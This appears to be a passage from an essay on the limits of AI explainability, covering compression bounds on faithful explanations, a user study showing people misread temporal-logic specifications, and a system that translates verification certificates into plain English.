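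In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates an AI system. Suppose the shortest program that behaves exactly like the system is a million bits long. Any explanation with a shorter program must give a different output from the system for at least one input, because otherwise the million-bit program would not be the shortest.

Counting programs shows that few possible behaviours have a short, exact explanation. There are about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits, but 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of five yes-or-no inputs, so at most one in 2,048 of these assignments can have an exact explanation of 20 bits or fewer. But trained networks are far from random assignments, and some have very short descriptions. For example, the three-neuron network computes 2·max(x₁ − x₂, 0), a formula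 simpler than the network itself. How short an exact explanation can be depends on the complexity of the behaviour, which the number of parameters may greatly overstate.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This conflicts less with existing law than it might seem. In CK's case, the EU Court focused on how a company had used one customer's data, and American lenders must list the principal reasons for a particular refusal. Neither rule requires a short description of everything the model would do for every applicant. Under Rao's own results, explanations can be much simpler when they need to be accurate only in a limited region.

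A 2026 paper, *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, considers standalone explanations, which must accept inputs, produce outputs and be verifiable without access to the original model. The paper counts everything needed to use such an explanation, including the code that converts inputs and outputs, the rule for when the explanation applies, any corrections and the certificate. If this package exactly reproduces a finite record of the model's inputs and outputs, one can turn it into a program that does the same. Apart from a fixed overhead, the package therefore can't be much smaller than the shortest program with that behaviour.

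An explanation that covers only some inputs or allows some errors can still be short, but only if those inputs or errors are simple to describe. Suppose a bank says its model refuses everyone with a missed payment, with 10,000 exceptions among a million customers. If the exceptions are exactly the customers over 70, a few words can describe them, but if they follow no pattern, the bank needs a list. Identifying one customer in a million takes about 20 bits, so a plain list would take about 200,000 bits. In the paper's experiments, there were large gaps between the size of the visible explanation and its size with these descriptions included.

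This limit doesn't apply to a verifier's certificate, for two reasons. The checker reads the network's weights along with the certificate, so the certificate doesn't have to be sufficient on its own. A safety theorem also doesn't determine the network's outputs. For example, "The score never falls when income rises" is one line long for a network of any size, because it is true of many different scoring rules.

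Suzuki and Wang add the model's performance to the trade-off. They prove that four things can't all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. Leaving out small terms, their inequality for a question and its correct answer is

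surprise of the answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the answer,

with everything measured in bits. The surprise is low if the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer.

The argument comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can encode the answer in about as many bits as its surprise. The explanation provides those probabilities, so the answer can be reproduced from the explanation and the encoded answer. Their combined length therefore can't be less than the length of the shortest program that produces the answer.

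This limit is weak for a single question. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so an answer's complexity is never much more than its length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and a person who can read a chatbot's reply could presumably read an explanation of about the same length.

The inequality is much more restrictive for a single explanation of the whole model, because we can apply it to many questions at once. Suppose a model has memorised a billion unrelated six-digit numbers and always recalls them correctly. Each number contains about 20 bits of information, so a completely faithful explanation would need about 20 billion bits, which would take five years to read day and night. The model's weights are a completely faithful explanation in this sense, but they are no easier to read, since a model with 7 billion parameters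 stored at 4 bits each takes up 28 billion bits.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that research and regulation should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. That is sensible advice, though the theorem doesn't prove that language models need it. They acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating how complex a real task is, and that the complexity of natural language is a hypothesis supported by the long failure of simpler programs. Their theorem also covers only explanations with no error, and they leave open how much shorter a slightly wrong explanation could be.

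### Can people read a specification?

A safety theorem can be short despite these limits, but it is useful to people only if they understand it, and researchers have often assumed that they would. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable by people. None had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

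Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what must happen over time. In signal temporal logic, the variety used in the study, a formula might state that a robot's height stays below 1.69 at every moment between times 470 and 491, or that the robot reaches a certain place at some moment in that period. G, for "globally", marks the first kind of condition, and F, for "finally", marks the second.

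The experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They saw small boards for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting a red opponent. The red pieces never moved. Each board came with a specification for blue's plan, and participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
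- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan meets the specification but lets blue lose.

Participants practised with feedback, then each answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in every answer. They earned more money for more correct answers. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and some in English, with one condition per line and indentation to show how the conditions fitted together. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols.

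On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing at random among three answers. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores. Participants did not do significantly better with English sentences or decision trees than with formulas. The complexity of the specification also made no significant difference, though all the specifications were fairly small.

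Participants tended to accept the specifications they were given, so they were mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and Siu and colleagues found that those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

A reader could miss a fault even in a simple specification. Suppose one is meant to describe winning, and requires blue to avoid red at all times, to reach the flag at some moment in the first ten steps and to be at home at some moment in the first fifteen. Blue starts at home, so it meets the last condition before it moves, and a plan in which it reaches the flag and stays there satisfies the specification. The writer should have required blue to be at home *after* reaching the flag.

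One can object that the experiment asked people to do a verifier's job. Deciding whether every permitted plan wins requires searching through the plans, which a computer can do unaided. Someone could understand every line of a specification and still fail at this search. An earlier experiment supports this distinction between understanding and searching. Bollin and colleagues asked students on a verification course to interpret specifications in Z, another formal language. The students correctly interpreted 89% of individual symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Greenman and colleagues found that students and researchers who knew temporal logic tended to translate formulas into English well, but made more mistakes when writing formulas from English descriptions.

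The objection does not remove the problem, because a verifier can test a specification only against another precise statement. In the game, the definition of winning was already precise. For a lender or an aircraft maker, the specification is often the first precise statement anyone has written, so a person has to judge whether it captures what they meant. The most dangerous mistake at this stage is missing a case that the specification wrongly allows, and it was the one participants made most readily. Experience in the subject may be of limited help. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about specifications. When a specification referred to familiar real-world things, they fell back on everyday assumptions about those things.

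### Certificates in plain English

Another option is to leave the certificate unchanged and have a program describe it in ordinary language. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, tried this at J.P. Morgan. Their certificates came from verifying financial compliance procedures. Each procedure moves between named states such as "SanctionsScreening" and "CollateralCheck", and a certificate might list a path from one state to another, or a set of states that the procedure never leaves.

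Two small networks were trained to work in opposite directions, much like the pair that translates a language model's activations into text. One turns a certificate into a few sentences, copying the names of states directly from the certificate. The other must reconstruct the certificate from those sentences alone. An ordinary program then compares the reconstruction with the original. A text counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no incorrect facts. For example, a text fails if it places a state in a repeating loop when the procedure passes through that state only once, because the reconstruction will contain the error.

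On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the texts were sound. The researchers also tested four language models on the same task, in every combination of writer and reader. The best pair, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, scored 76.1%.

The comparison gives the small networks an advantage. Their system had 37 ways of generating the text for each certificate. For the harder types, it tried all of them and kept the text whose reconstruction recovered the most facts. The language models had no such search. When the small networks used only their best single setting, they scored 61.7%, well below the language models. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the search is practical for their system because it takes about a fifth of a second, whereas 37 attempts by a language model would take about six minutes. That is a fair point about speed, but the comparison still doesn't show which kind of system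 writes better explanations when both can search.

The score also depends on how familiar the wording is. The networks learned from texts that followed 48 templates, and the main test used the same templates. On texts that followed new templates, soundness fell to 82.4%.

The two networks could develop a hidden code, as with the translations of activations. To test for one, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the texts before passing them to the second network, using the single setting that had scored 61.7%. Swapping two state names reduced the score to 17.1%, and shuffling the words reduced it to 6.2%. The second network therefore relies on the names and their order, as a person would, although the researchers don't claim to have ruled out every kind of hidden code.

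All of this measures whether the texts preserve the facts in a certificate, not whether a reader understands them. A text can also be sound while leaving facts out, since the test covers only errors, and the researchers report omissions separately. People who manage the bank's procedures said the texts were comprehensible and suitable for compliance reports, but nobody tested whether readers could answer questions about them or spot a mistake. The researchers leave a formal evaluation with people to future work. The game experiment is some reason to do one, because putting specifications into English did not noticeably help people judge them.

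The sample texts also explain less than they seem to. One reports that a safety property holds, lists eight states and adds that "the invariant is closed under all transitions and excludes unsafe states". A compliance officer would have to know that this means the procedure can never leave the eight states, and that none of them is unsafe. The text does not identify the property, calling it only "the property". It also gives no reason why the procedure stays within those states, such as a rule that no payment goes out before a sanctions check. That reason lies in the procedure's design, and the certificate does not record it.

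Size is also an obstacle. The system begins to perform poorly when a certificate has more than about 15 states spread over three or more lists. A trimmed ACAS Xu certificate has 53,000 lists of multipliers, and a faithful translation would be a very long text consisting of arithmetic. A useful summary would have to omit nearly all of it, and someone would have to decide what matters. The round trip can't help with that decision because it favours texts from which the whole certificate can be recovered.

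### Checked before anyone understands

Mathematicians faced a similar gap between checking a proof and understanding it with the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved by computer in 1976. Gonthier's 2005 version leaves almost no doubt that every step is right, but nobody has read its millions of cases. A proof checker tests only whether each step is valid, so a person still has to follow the argument to see which ideas the proof depends on.

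Human readers can also misjudge whether a long proof is complete. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, in a proof that fills thousands of pages of journal articles. But the part on quasithin groups was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Machines can check every step of proofs this long more reliably than people can.

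People can read the theorem and its assumptions while machines check everything else. This suits safety proofs well because the part that people have to read can be short. For the lender's theorem, they would need to know that the score never falls when income rises and every other input stays the same, which range of incomes the proof covers, and whether it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. An auditor could read that in a few minutes and would learn nothing more about the lender from the multipliers.

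But the game experiment showed that reading the theorem properly is harder than it looks, and it deserves some of the effort that now goes into checking proofs. Verifiers could help by producing examples. In the flag game, a reader who asked for a few plans that meet the faulty specification might soon see one in which blue never comes home, which would make the mistake obvious. A lender could look at pairs of applicants the income theorem does not cover, such as two people who differ in both income and debt. Siu and colleagues recommend better presentation and training, and want researchers to test such aids on people before claiming that they work.

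A reader can understand the theorem perfectly without knowing why it is true. This hardly matters to a pilot who wants to know what the collision-avoidance network will advise, but it matters more to an engineer who retrains the network and finds that the proof no longer holds. The verifier may return a counterexample, an encounter where the new network gives the wrong advice. To find out what the old network was doing right, the engineer would have to search 53,000 lists of multipliers or go back to studying the network itself.
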